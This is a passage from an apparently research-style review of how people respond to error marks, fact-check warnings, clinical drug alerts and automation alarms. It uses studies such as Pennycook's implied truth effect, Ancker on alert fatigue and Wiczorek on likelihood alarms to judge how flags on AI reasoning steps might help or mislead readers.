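| Errors | Found in plain text | Found with underlining on |
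|---|---|---|
| Low confidence (underlined) | 81% | 92% |
| High confidence (not underlined) | 82% | 71% |
| All | 81% | 84% |

The gain on underlined errors was statistically significant. The loss on errors that weren't underlined was equally large but not significant (p = 0.085), so the evidence for it is only suggestive. The overall gain of three points could easily be due to chance. People took about the same time with and without underlining. They didn't click on more correct words when it was on, so the gain on underlined errors wasn't just a result of clicking on everything underlined.

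Underlining could also mark missing words. Where the recogniser had identified a possible word between two others but left it out, the display showed an underlined gap, which was wider when a missing word was more likely. A system that compares several AI solutions could perhaps mark a likely missing step in a similar way, but only if some of the solutions included that step.

Newer speech recognisers make fewer mistakes, but marking uncertain words hasn't clearly become more useful. In *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces*, Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann (2025) asked 36 German speakers to correct transcripts while the recording played. Participants couldn't pause or replay it, so they had little attention to spare. Their corrections reduced the error rate by 47% with no marks, 48% with marks on about 4% of the words, and 45%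 with marks on 13% to 21% of the words.

With the sparser marks, people were significantly more likely to edit a marked error than an unmarked one, but there was no significant difference with the denser marks. The sparser marks may have moved people's attention from unmarked errors to marked ones without increasing the total they corrected. But the marked errors may have been easier to notice anyway, and the experiment didn't compare the same errors with and without marks. Kuhn and colleagues had warned participants that unmarked words weren't always correct, which may have limited any complacency.

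Spelling and grammar checkers mark errors in text, but they miss errors that happen to be real words, such as "their" for "there". The San Mateo Daily Journal reported an experiment by Dennis Galletta, a professor of information systems, in which students checked a page of text with or without such software. Students with high verbal test scores made 5 errors on average without it and 16 with it. Students with lower scores averaged 12.3 errors without it and 17 with it.

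The stronger students lost nearly all of their advantage, possibly because they stopped looking for errors the software had missed. But a checker can also mark correct text, and a student who follows a bad suggestion adds a new error. The totals combine missed and added errors, so they can't show how much of the increase came from unmarked errors.

### Headlines without warnings

The reassuring effect of a missing mark is easiest to see when people don't have to search for anything. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) studied what happens when a social media site puts warnings on some false headlines but not others. They argue that an unlabelled headline gains credibility because readers can't tell whether fact-checkers have approved it or never looked at it.

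A simplified version of their model, which ignores fact-checkers' mistakes, shows why. Let q be the reader's initial belief that a headline is true, and let c be the chance that fact-checkers have looked at it. True headlines never get a warning, while false ones escape it only if nobody has checked them. After seeing no warning, the reader should therefore believe the headline with probability

q / (q + (1 − q) × (1 − c))

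Suppose half the headlines on a site are false, and fact-checkers check a random half of all headlines. If the site labels only the false headlines they find, a reader's belief that an unlabelled headline is true should rise from 50% to 67%. If the site also labels the headlines they find to be true, an unlabelled headline must be one that nobody has checked, so the reader's belief should stay at 50%.

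In the first experiment, 5,271 online workers rated 24 headlines, half of them false. One group saw no warnings, and the other saw "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" under half of the false headlines. On a scale from 0 to 1, the first group gave false headlines an average accuracy rating of 0.220. The second group's average was 0.187 for headlines with a warning and 0.229 for false headlines without one. The effect on headlines without a warning was statistically significant but tiny.

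Clearer labels had larger effects in the second experiment, in which 1,568 people said whether they would consider sharing each headline. Some of them saw three-quarters of the false headlines stamped "FALSE" in red. The table shows how often people would consider sharing false headlines.

| Labels in use | False headlines with a label | False headlines without a label |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 29.8% |
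| "FALSE" only | 16.1% | 36.2% |
| "FALSE" and "TRUE" | 13.7% | 26.9% |

When the site labelled only false headlines, 38.3% of participants said afterwards that they thought unlabelled ones had passed a check, compared with 16.0% when it labelled true headlines too. This supports the idea that people's beliefs about the checking caused the effect. However, the "TRUE" labels also made people less willing to share true headlines that had no label.

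Both experiments come from the same paper, and they measure what people believe or would share, not how carefully they look for mistakes. Headlines are also an imperfect comparison for reasoning steps, because fact-checkers never look at most headlines, whereas a flagging system usually scores every step. An unmarked step has therefore usually been checked, but a reader would be wrong to assume that the check was reliable.

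### How many errors the marks need to cover

Whether marks help overall depends on flag recall and on two differences from a page with no marks. Let G be the increase in the catch rate on marked errors and L the decrease on unmarked ones. From the catch-rate formula in the first section, marks do more good than harm when recall is greater than

L / (G + L)

The table applies this to the experiments that measured both effects. For headlines, G is the fall in belief or sharing for false headlines with a warning, L is the rise for false headlines without one, and recall is the share of false headlines with a warning. For the transcripts, recall isn't given directly, but the catch rates imply that the recogniser underlined about 62% of the errors.

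| Experiment | G (points) | L (points) | Recall needed | Actual recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech transcripts | 11 | 11 | 50% | about 62% |
| Headlines, accuracy | 3.3 | 0.9 | 21% | 50% |
| Headlines, sharing | 13.7 | 6.4 | 32% | 75% |

In all three cases, the marks covered enough errors to produce a net benefit, though only a slight one for the transcripts. Pennycook and colleagues likewise estimate that warnings would do more harm than good if they covered fewer than about a third of false headlines, and they consider such low coverage likely on a real site. In Alberdi's comparison, no level of coverage would have produced a net benefit, because readers with the software did no better even on correctly marked cancers.

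These thresholds treat all errors as equally serious. If the unmarked errors in the transcripts mattered twice as much as the marked ones, the recall needed would rise from 50% to 67%, and the underlining would do slightly more harm than good. Unmarked errors in reasoning could easily be more serious than marked ones if the flags mostly catch arithmetic slips and miss false assumptions or omitted steps.

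G and L also depend on how much readers trust the marks. False marks lower G if readers start to ignore them. L rises when readers have seen many errors correctly marked, because they have more reason to relax about the unmarked steps. That may do little harm while recall stays high, but recall can fall on harder problems, and Alberdi's readers mostly didn't notice when it fell. With the transcript figures, a fall in recall from 62% to 40% would turn a gain of about three points into a loss of about two.

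## Why do clinicians override most alerts?

Clinicians override most prescribing alerts mainly because most of the alerts give no good reason to change the prescription, so many overrides are correct. In some hospitals, though, clinicians dismiss serious alerts almost as often as trivial ones, which suggests habit more than judgement and lets some dangerous prescriptions through. Prescribing alerts concern a in the catch-rate formula, the share of correctly marked errors that people act on, whereas the evidence on unmarked errors concerned b.

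### What happens when an alert fires

When a doctor orders a drug, the hospital's software compares the order with the patient's record, including known allergies, kidney function and other drugs. If the order matches a rule, an alert interrupts the doctor. An alert about two drugs that interact describes the interaction and its possible harm. It often also recommends monitoring the patient, changing the dose or stopping a drug, according to *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts*. The doctor accepts the alert by changing the order, or overrides it by continuing with the order. Many systems ask the doctor to choose a reason for the override from a list.

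Alert rules are often broad. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) describes the allergy alerts at a large hospital in Alabama. An alert fires when a doctor orders a drug that is listed as an allergy for the patient, or any drug in the same class or allergen group. Ordering codeine for a patient with a morphine allergy on file would therefore set off an alert. In 2023, only 9.7% of the alerts concerned the listed drug itself.

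A doctor can override an alert and still follow its advice. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, found that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 interaction alerts in 2020. In 60% of those overrides, the doctor gave the reason "will monitor as recommended" or "will adjust the dose as recommended". Doctors who then did so were following the alert's advice, even though the system logged an override. The data don't show how many did.

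### How often overrides are right

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies from several countries. Average override rates ranged from 46.2% to 96.2%. Pharmacists and doctors compared the reasons for the overrides with guidelines and patients' charts, and judged between 29.4% and 100% of the overrides appropriate.

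Much of the variation in that second range comes from the type of alert. The 29.4% is from a study of kidney-related dosing alerts, and the 100% is for allergy alerts in outpatients. The studies probably also used different standards for what counts as an appropriate override. Two of them looked at interaction alerts in intensive care at about the same time, and reviewers judged 82% of the overrides appropriate in one and none in the other. Reviewers within a study usually agreed with each other, but that doesn't show that different studies used the same rules.

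A high override rate is therefore a poor measure of missed dangers. In intensive care, according to *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients*, clinicians override about 90% of interaction alerts, and about 84% of those overrides seem appropriate. Out of 1,000 alerts, that gives:

| Response | Alerts |
|---|---|
| Accepted | 100 |
| Overridden, appropriately | 756 |
| Overridden, inappropriately | 144 |

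If all 100 accepted alerts deserved action, then 244 of the 1,000 alerts did, a precision of 24%. Clinicians acted on 100 of those 244, so a is about 41%. This is much higher than the 10% acceptance rate, but clinicians still dismissed more than half of the alerts that deserved action.

That precision is typical. *Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, an evidence review for the US government agency AHRQ, cites estimates of alert precision from 8% to 83%, most between 20% and 40%.

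Inappropriate overrides can hurt patients. Poly's review included five studies that looked at harm from drugs, and all five found more harm after inappropriate overrides. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 496 overrides by the 62 primary care providers who overrode drug interaction alerts most often. Reviewers judged 158 of the overrides inappropriate. Of these, 34 raised the patient's risk of serotonin syndrome, a dangerous drug reaction, and 26 raised the risk of heart damage.

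Override rates haven't fallen since Poly's review, at least for allergy alerts. At the Alabama hospital, clinicians overrode 98.9% of 101,492 allergy alerts in 2023.

### Overload, repetition or useless alerts

People often blame alert fatigue for these rates, but the term covers more than one cause, and each cause calls for a different remedy:

- Overload means that clinicians get too much information at once to pick out what matters. If this is the cause, they should respond better when fewer alerts arrive together or when their work is simpler.
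- Desensitisation means that people stop reacting to an alert they have seen many times. If this is the cause, it should help to retire old alerts or change how they look.
- Low usefulness means that clinicians dismiss alerts because experience has taught them that few are worth acting on. If this is the cause, a new design or a quieter clinic won't help much, but more accurate alerts will.

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested overload and desensitisation as explanations for overrides, using records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City. The records covered three and a half years and included about 326,000 drug alerts and 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations and cancer screening. A typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders and nearly 1,000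 drug alerts a year.

Clinicians who got more reminders per visit than the median accepted 15.8% of them, compared with 26.7% for those below the median. The likelihood of accepting a reminder fell 30% with each additional reminder per visit. It also fell 10% with each rise of five percentage points in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. The number of patients or visits a year made no measurable difference, so being busy in general doesn't seem to be the problem.

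Ancker and colleagues followed six new reminders to test whether clinicians become desensitised to familiar alerts. If they do, acceptance should have started high and then declined. This happened only with the flu vaccination reminder, and the researchers suspect acceptance fell because more patients had already had the vaccine elsewhere by late in the season.

The test was weak because it covered only six reminders. Clinicians who already saw thousands of messages a year may also have stopped reacting to alerts before the new ones appeared. The researchers couldn't run this test on drug alerts because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of those, so the rate had almost no room to fall. In an earlier study they cite, however, clinicians' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

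The evidence for overload is also ambiguous, because even a clinician with plenty of time might dismiss a repeated alert that carries little new information. Once clinicians had overridden a drug alert, they overrode later repeats for the same patient 99.9% of the time, which is reasonable if nothing about the patient has changed. Clinicians who got more drug alerts per visit were more likely to accept reminders, the opposite of what we'd expect from overload, although the researchers think some unmeasured difference between patients may explain this. A small study of warfarin alerts that they cite supports overload more strongly. The only factor it linked to inappropriate overrides was the number of noncritical alerts that arrived at the same time. Clinicians may dismiss bad alerts because they aren't useful, but that doesn't easily explain why they dismiss more good alerts when bad ones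 appear alongside.

### Are clinicians just being sensible?

There is good evidence that most alerts aren't worth acting on. *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients* reports that only one alert in eleven justified action before the patient's next regular visit. In the other cases, the doctor was already dealing with the interaction or it wasn't relevant to the patient. Even a "very severe" label doesn't guarantee relevance. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* covers 38,409 alerts with that label at a teaching hospital, where doctors overrode 88.2% of them. When pharmacists reviewed overrides, they recommended a change in only 3.2% of cases. One pairing of blood thinners accounted for about half of the alerts.

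Whether it makes sense to read an alert depends on more than how often alerts are right. Let p be the chance that an alert matters, H the harm that acting on it would prevent, and C the cost of checking it. Checking is worthwhile when

p × H > C

If one alert in eleven matters, checking is worthwhile when the harm prevented outweighs the effort of eleven checks. A fatal reaction surely does, though mild nausea may not. Sensible clinicians would therefore dismiss many alerts quickly but take more time over those that warn of possible death.

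Clinicians don't seem to reliably consider how severe a patient's past reaction was when they override allergy alerts. *High Override Rate for Opioid Drug-allergy Interaction Alerts* (Topaz, Seger and colleagues, 2015) studied ten years of alerts at two Boston hospitals. Clinicians overrode 87.8% of alerts when the recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening, compared with 89% when it wasn't. The match between the drug and the recorded allergy made more difference. Clinicians overrode about 70% to 76% of alerts when the drug was the one listed as an allergy, and more than 90% when it was only related. They may have used their own knowledge of the drugs and largely disregarded the recorded severity.

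At the Alabama hospital, override rates varied little with the type of alert or the patient. Clinicians overrode 98.5% of alerts about life-threatening reactions and 98.9% of the others. They were equally likely to override an alert whether or not the patient had had the drug before. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* provides a comparison with alerts warning that a patient's genes may slow the breakdown of certain common painkillers.

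| Share of alerts overridden | Patient had taken the drug, or one like it, before | No record of this |
|---|---|---|
| Allergy alerts, Alabama | 98.9% | 98.8% |
| Gene-based painkiller alerts | 60% | 4% |

With the gene-based alerts, clinicians nearly always changed the order for patients new to such painkillers but often left it alone for patients who had already taken them, so they seem to have been using judgement. Overall, they accepted 63% of the alerts, and the rate stayed between 60% and 66% from 2020 to 2024, with no sign of a steady decline. These alerts were rare, at 2,361 in five years, and each was based on the patient's own test result. The two systems differ in too many ways to show which feature mattered, but the comparison shows that clinicians don't automatically dismiss alerts.

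Masud and colleagues think habit may explain some of the overrides in Alabama. Doctors there told them informally that they often anticipate a false alert and pick a meaningless reason, such as the default option, to get past it. Studies that use stated reasons to judge whether overrides are appropriate may therefore be unreliable.

Clinicians also dismiss alerts because they come at a bad time. Hospital staff in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared as they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it to do something else. Even an accurate alert can fail if it arrives when the clinician isn't ready to use it.

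### Grading alerts by severity

Software could pick out the serious alerts if clinicians can't. *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two academic hospitals whose systems used the same service to check for interactions. One system displayed alerts differently according to severity and blocked the most dangerous orders, while the other displayed all alerts alike.

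| Alerts accepted | With severity tiers | Without tiers |
|---|---|---|
| Most severe | 100% | 34% |
| Moderately severe | 29% | 10% |
| All | 29% | 10% |

The 100% shows only that the block worked, since doctors couldn't override those alerts. The result for moderately severe alerts is more informative. Doctors were almost three times as likely to accept them at the hospital with tiers. But the researchers didn't assign hospitals to systems at random, so differences between the hospitals or their staff could explain some of the gap. Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week* contrasts this result with a study of outpatient prescribing, in which clinicians were only slightly more likely to accept high-severity alerts than other alerts.

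The effort an override takes may matter more than the label. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines a three-level system at an eye, ear, nose and throat hospital in Shanghai. The system flagged 123,914 prescriptions in 2024.

| Level | What the doctor had to do | Flagged prescriptions stopped |
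|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Nothing | 1.0% |
| Warning | Revise the prescription or give a reason | 54.2% |
| Mandatory | Revise the prescription | 96.9% |

Doctors almost never acted on alerts that didn't require a response. But the alert levels may have covered different kinds of problems, so the results don't show how much requiring a response mattered by itself.

A change at the same hospital suggests that people can get many more alerts and still respond to them if the alerts are good. In April 2024, pharmacists rewrote the dosing rule for a children's nasal spray. Alerts about its dose rose from between two and four a month to 3,022 in May. Over the year, doctors withdrew or changed the prescription in about 85% of these cases. The share of all flagged prescriptions that the system stopped rose from 22% in March to 40% in May. By December it had fallen to 33%, close to the level expected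 from the earlier trend.

### Removing alerts that don't help

A lower override rate doesn't necessarily mean that clinicians are paying more attention to alerts. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after staff retired irrelevant alerts. If the pharmacists had accepted 70 of every 1,000 alerts, and staff then removed 500 that nobody ever accepted, the pharmacists would still accept 70, but out of 500. The override rate would fall from 93% to 86% without any change in how they treated the remaining alerts. Removing the irrelevant alerts would still save them time.

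A Dutch trial avoided the problem by counting the high-risk drug combinations that patients received. Nine intensive care units switched, at randomly assigned times, to a system that gave alerts only for high-risk interactions. Among 9,887 patients, the number of high-risk combinations fell by 12–14%, according to *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients*, and staff properly monitored more of the combinations they gave. Four of the nine units had no interaction alerts before the trial, so the result combines the effects of removing poor alerts and introducing good ones.

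AHRQ's review describes further evidence for selective alerts. When researchers ran two commercial systems on the same patients, the one that took more account of each patient's record produced 93% fewer alerts and was better at detecting real problems. So a system with better information can give fewer alerts without missing more real problems. In two other studies, hospitals removed or modified inappropriate allergy alerts for a group of antibiotics that includes penicillin, and severe allergic reactions didn't become more common, though AHRQ rates the evidence on allergy alerts as very weak.

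Another option is to suppress an allergy alert when the patient has already taken the drug safely. In Topaz's study, clinicians most often justified an override by recording that the patient had tolerated the drug before, a reason they gave 29% of the time. In Alabama, 70% of the alerts were for patients who had previously received the drug, and 52% were for patients who had received it after someone recorded the allergy. Masud and colleagues estimate that a hospital could suppress 52% to 70% of its allergy alerts this way, but they haven't tested it.

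The lower figure is the safer guide. If the patient last received the drug before anyone recorded the allergy, that dose could have caused the reaction. Even a later dose doesn't show that the patient tolerated the drug, so a safe filter would also have to check what happened after it.

### Blocking the order

A hard stop prevents the doctor from placing the order. In a trial published in 2010, Brian Strom and colleagues tested a slightly weaker version on two drugs that can cause serious bleeding when taken together, the blood thinner warfarin and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. According to Penn Medicine, the researchers randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals to two groups. In one group, the computer blocked the order unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both drugs. In the other, a pharmacist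 warned the clinician, as was usual at the hospitals.

The near-hard stop changed orders far more often. Clinicians didn't reorder the drug within ten minutes in 57.2% of cases, compared with 13.5% in the other group. But an ethics board ended the trial after six months because four patients had waited too long for a drug they needed. The delays lasted up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*, though none of the four came to harm.

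The near-hard stop fired 194 times, and about one alert in 50 led to a serious delay. If clinicians had reordered at the same rate as in the other group, they would have dropped about 26 orders instead of 111, so there was roughly one serious delay for every 21 additional orders dropped. Some patients need both drugs, so it isn't clear how many of those 21 orders would have harmed anyone. Strom called this pair one of the very few interactions "that have been shown to matter", so a hard stop on an ordinary alert would probably do worse.

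The same ethics board had at first rejected the trial because the near-hard stop seemed so obviously better that denying it to the other group would be unfair.

### What applies to flags on reasoning steps

The problem most likely to carry over to AI reasoning is that most alerts are of little use. The imaginary flagging system in the first section had a precision of 12.5%, lower than most estimates for drug alerts, so readers could have as much reason as these doctors to dismiss flags. As with overrides, though, a high dismissal rate wouldn't show that the flags had failed, because readers should dismiss a flag on a correct step.

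A drug alert interrupts an action, while a step flag appears in text that someone is already reading. Step flags are therefore better timed than an alert that appears when a doctor opens a chart, but they are also easier to skip. In *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools*, clinicians responded much more often to alerts that interrupted them than to alerts that didn't. The Shanghai reminders, which required no response, are perhaps the closest match to an ordinary step flag, and they stopped 1% of prescriptions.

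Doctors can make good decisions with alerts that don't interrupt them. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* examined such a system. Most of its alerts didn't fit the patient's situation, but doctors mostly responded appropriately. Doctors often know things about the patient that the software doesn't, though. Someone reading an AI's solution to a problem they couldn't solve themselves lacks that advantage, so their decision to dismiss a flag deserves less trust.

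Drug alerts also come from fixed rules. The same pair of drugs triggers the same message every time, so a doctor can learn that one message is nearly always useless and keep reading the others. A flag based on a confidence score can appear on any kind of step. Unless the score has a recognisable weakness, such as marking every unusual name, readers can learn only how often its flags are right overall, and a run of false flags may lead them to ignore all flags.

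Severity tiers for drug alerts are hard to copy in an interface that flags uncertain steps, because a tier describes how much harm an interaction could do, while a confidence score describes how likely a step is to be wrong. An interface that ranked flags by confidence alone could place a likely error in an unimportant aside above a less likely error that would change the answer.

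## Does it help operators to know how sure the automation is?

Telling operators how sure an automated system is changes what they do, but often doesn't make them better at distinguishing its good advice from its bad. It has helped when people couldn't check the system themselves and when the system's low-confidence advice was usually wrong. In one experiment, showing people the system's reasoning improved accuracy, while confidence labels had no overall effect. Most of this research comes from aviation and process control, where people often have to monitor machines that rarely fail.

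### Why people miss automation failures

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft for four 30-minute sessions. Participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine watched for malfunctions, and they had to notice when the routine missed one. For some participants, the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share switched between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants whose routine had constant reliability noticed far fewer of the misses than those whose routine varied.

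The malfunctions weren't especially hard to see. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) reports that participants detected more than 70% of them when they monitored by hand. Participants also did very well when watching the automation was their only task, however reliable it was. They did worse when other work competed for their attention.

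Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, describe complacency as a shift of attention from the automated task to the manual ones. They cite eye-tracking research in which operators who missed automation errors had looked less at the part of the screen that showed the automated process. Putting that display in the centre of the screen didn't solve the problem. The shift can be reasonable, since someone with three jobs should probably spend the least time on the one a machine does well, but it leaves nobody watching when the machine fails. According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, complacency affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice doesn't overcome it.

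In most experiments with highlighted AI output, the participants' only task was to judge or correct that output. Parasuraman's participants did well in a similar condition. People who use an AI's answer as one part of a larger job may check it less carefully, so these experiments could understate complacency.

### Acting on alarms and relaxing in silence

Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, distinguish two responses to an alarm system. Compliance is the tendency to act when the alarm sounds, and reliance is the tendency not to act while it is silent. Both are changes in response bias, so researchers can measure them by how far the alarm system moves a person's criterion, the amount of evidence they need before they call something a problem. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use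 of Decision Automation*, use these formulas:

compliance = criterion without the system − criterion after an alarm

reliance = criterion when there is no alarm − criterion without the system

Compliance tends to raise the catch rate on flagged errors (a in the catch-rate formula), while reliance tends to lower the catch rate on unflagged ones (b).

In principle, compliance should depend on how often alarms are correct, and reliance on how often nothing is wrong when there is no alarm. In the earlier example of 2,000 reasoning steps, 12.5% of the flagged steps were wrong and 99.3% of the unflagged ones were correct. False flags would therefore give readers a reason to dismiss flags, but no reason to change how they treat unflagged steps.

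People don't keep the two responses so separate. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, gave 32 students two tasks at once. They used a joystick to keep a moving target under control, and they watched a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. The gauge went out of its safe range in half of the 80 trials. One group had no help, and the others had a spoken alarm of one of three kinds:

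- The perfect alarm made no mistakes.
- The false-alarm-prone system caught all 40 failures but also gave 32 false alarms.
- The miss-prone system never gave a false alarm but missed 32 of the 40 failures.

Both faulty systems were right in 60% of trials, and the researchers told participants in advance which kind of mistake to expect.

| Alarm | d-prime for gauge failures | Response time after a true alarm |
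|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 0.9 s (no alarm) |
| Perfect | 3.2 | 0.4 s |
| False-alarm-prone | 2.0 | 1.7 s |
| Miss-prone | 2.6 | 0.4 s |

Misses reduced only people's reliance on the system's silence. People with the miss-prone system responded to its alarms as fast as people with the perfect one, but they watched the gauge closely when there was no alarm and went along with only 5% of the misses. Their steering suffered as a result.

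False alarms damaged both responses. People whose system gave false alarms took about four times as long to respond to true alarms as people with the perfect system, apparently because they checked the gauge first. They also steered worse before any alarm had sounded, which suggests they kept looking at the gauge even though their system never missed a failure. They were significantly worse at judging the gauge than people with no alarm.

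Dixon and colleagues suggest several reasons why false alarms might make people trust silence less. The frequent alarms could have disrupted the steering task by drawing attention away from it. False alarms are also easier to notice than misses, so they may lower people's trust in the whole system. Or people may have checked the gauge in advance so they could judge the next alarm quickly.

The groups had only about eight people each, and real systems rarely make so many mistakes. Still, the result suggests that false flags on reasoning steps wouldn't necessarily make readers careless about unmarked steps. Readers might check those steps more closely, which would raise b but use up the time the flags were supposed to save.

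The false-alarm group still responded to 93% of the real failures. Its low d-prime came mainly from agreeing with 35% of the false alarms. Someone who can't easily tell whether a flagged step is right might likewise reject correct steps.

### False alarms in air traffic control

Air traffic controllers get many false alarms, but there is little sign that this makes them ignore true ones. Their software warns them when two aircraft seem likely to get too close. *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) used flight path records to classify 495 of these alerts as true or false and to see how controllers responded. Overall, 45% were false, with rates ranging from 28% to 58%.

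Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no evidence that the unanswered alerts were true or that controllers at those centres responded more slowly. A companion paper, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009), covers 497 alerts at five facilities and also finds no link between the rate of false alerts and how often aircraft came too close to each other.

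Controllers often changed an aircraft's course before the alert appeared. They had their own view of the traffic and didn't need the alert to notice most conflicts. When a conflict was hard to visualise, they were more likely to wait for an alert (higher reliance) but less likely to act on it (lower compliance). This is worrying for AI reasoning, because readers often want help with the steps they find hardest to judge.

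Other field data show that controllers often leave alerts unanswered, but not whether they were right to do so. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* reports that controllers didn't respond to most of the alerts it examined, many of which were very brief. In *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008) estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings were nuisances at facilities handling flights between airports. The estimates relied partly on whether and when controllers responded, so a true alert that a controller wrongly ignored might have been counted as a nuisance. The study by Wickens and colleagues is therefore better evidence on this question.

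False alarms could do more harm when alerts are hard to tell apart. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024) suggests that if frequent false conflict alerts sound the same as other alarms, controllers may ignore those too. The Wickens studies don't rule this out, because they compare centres that may have differed in other ways.

### Alarms with more than two levels

An ordinary alarm gives the same signal whether a problem is slightly suspected or nearly certain. A likelihood alarm uses different signals, such as a yellow warning for a possible problem and a red alarm for a probable one. *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, 2014) compared the two kinds in a simulated chemical plant. The 44 participants did arithmetic to order chemicals while an automatic system checked 100 containers, about 30 of which were faulty. After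 each alert, participants had five seconds to decide whether to repair the container, which they couldn't inspect themselves.

All the systems were equally sensitive and gave 68 alerts. They differed only in how they divided those alerts into levels. The researchers told participants how often the alerts at each level were right.

| System | Alert level | Share of alerts that were right | Alerts participants acted on |
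|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Red | 43% | 38 of 68 |
| Three-stage | Red | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| | Yellow | 29% | 12 of 52 |
| Four-stage | Red | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| | Amber | 50% | 12 of 18 |
| | Yellow | 18% | 1 of 34 |

(The stages include the green light that the system showed when it detected no problem.)

Participants made significantly fewer wrong decisions with three stages than with the ordinary alarm, and fewer still with four. The improvement came from fewer unnecessary repairs. The number of faulty containers they missed didn't change significantly.

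With three or four stages, people acted on fewer alerts overall but chose better ones. Participants could not tell true alerts from false ones within a level, so 38 responses to alerts that are right 43% of the time should produce about 16 useful repairs and 22 unnecessary ones. The same calculation gives about 18 useful repairs and 10 unnecessary ones with three stages, and about 20 and 9 with four.

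An earlier experiment by Wiczorek and Manzey had a similar result. According to Wiczorek and colleagues, participants responded to about 70% of ordinary alarms. With a three-stage system, they responded to 99% of the red alarms but only 31% of the yellow warnings. Their overall response rate fell to 47%, mostly because they made a sensible choice about which alerts to ignore, not because alert fatigue got worse.

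Ignoring yellow warnings can mean missing many real faults, though, because about half of the true alerts in the three-stage system were yellow. In the experiment, a missed fault and an unnecessary repair carried the same penalty, so it made sense to ignore a warning that was right 29% of the time. If a missed fault had done ten times as much harm as an unnecessary repair, participants should have acted on every yellow warning. An interface with strong and weak flags would have the same problem if many errors had weak flags and readers learned to skip them.

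The extra stage may not explain why the four-stage system did better than the three-stage one. Participants almost never acted on its yellow warnings, so they may have treated yellow like green and the stages above it as an alarm. Wiczorek and colleagues point out that an ordinary alarm with a higher threshold might have worked just as well.

### When pilots can see the system's confidence

A system can give advice and show its confidence in it, instead of grading an alarm. *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) tested this with 30 flight instructors in a moving simulator. Each flew 28 approaches with an aid for detecting and handling ice on the aircraft. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half saw its current confidence, which changed from case to case.

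Pilots who saw the automated aid's current confidence had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. This is good evidence that seeing an aid's confidence can help trained people in a realistic task.

However, *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) notes that many of these pilots said they simply rejected all low-confidence advice. This usually worked because the aid's low-confidence advice was right only 25% of the time, compared with 89% for its high-confidence advice.

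The same strategy would work badly with most flags on reasoning steps. Someone who rejected every step flagged by the system in the first section would be wrong seven times out of eight.

### Why more detailed confidence may not help

*Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) found no clear benefit from telling people how sure an aid was. Participants had to say whether a picture made of random dots was mostly blue or mostly orange, which was hard because the more common colour covered only about 52% of the picture. They had help from an aid that was right 93% of the time. People did about equally well in experiments where the aid gave just a colour and in those where it also showed how strong its evidence was.

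In both cases, participants did much worse than they could have. The researchers compared the participants' results with seven models of how a person might combine their own judgement with an aid's, and the two least efficient models fitted best. One inefficient strategy the researchers consider is settling each disagreement with the aid by a mental coin toss. Someone who was right 75% of the time alone and did this with a 93% accurate aid would be right 84% of the time, compared with 93% if they accepted all of the aid's answers.

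According to Tatasciore and colleagues, a later paper by Bartlett and McCarley, *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence* (2019), found that changing how the aid expressed its confidence didn't improve how people used it. The formats tested included percentages and odds (39:1, for example).

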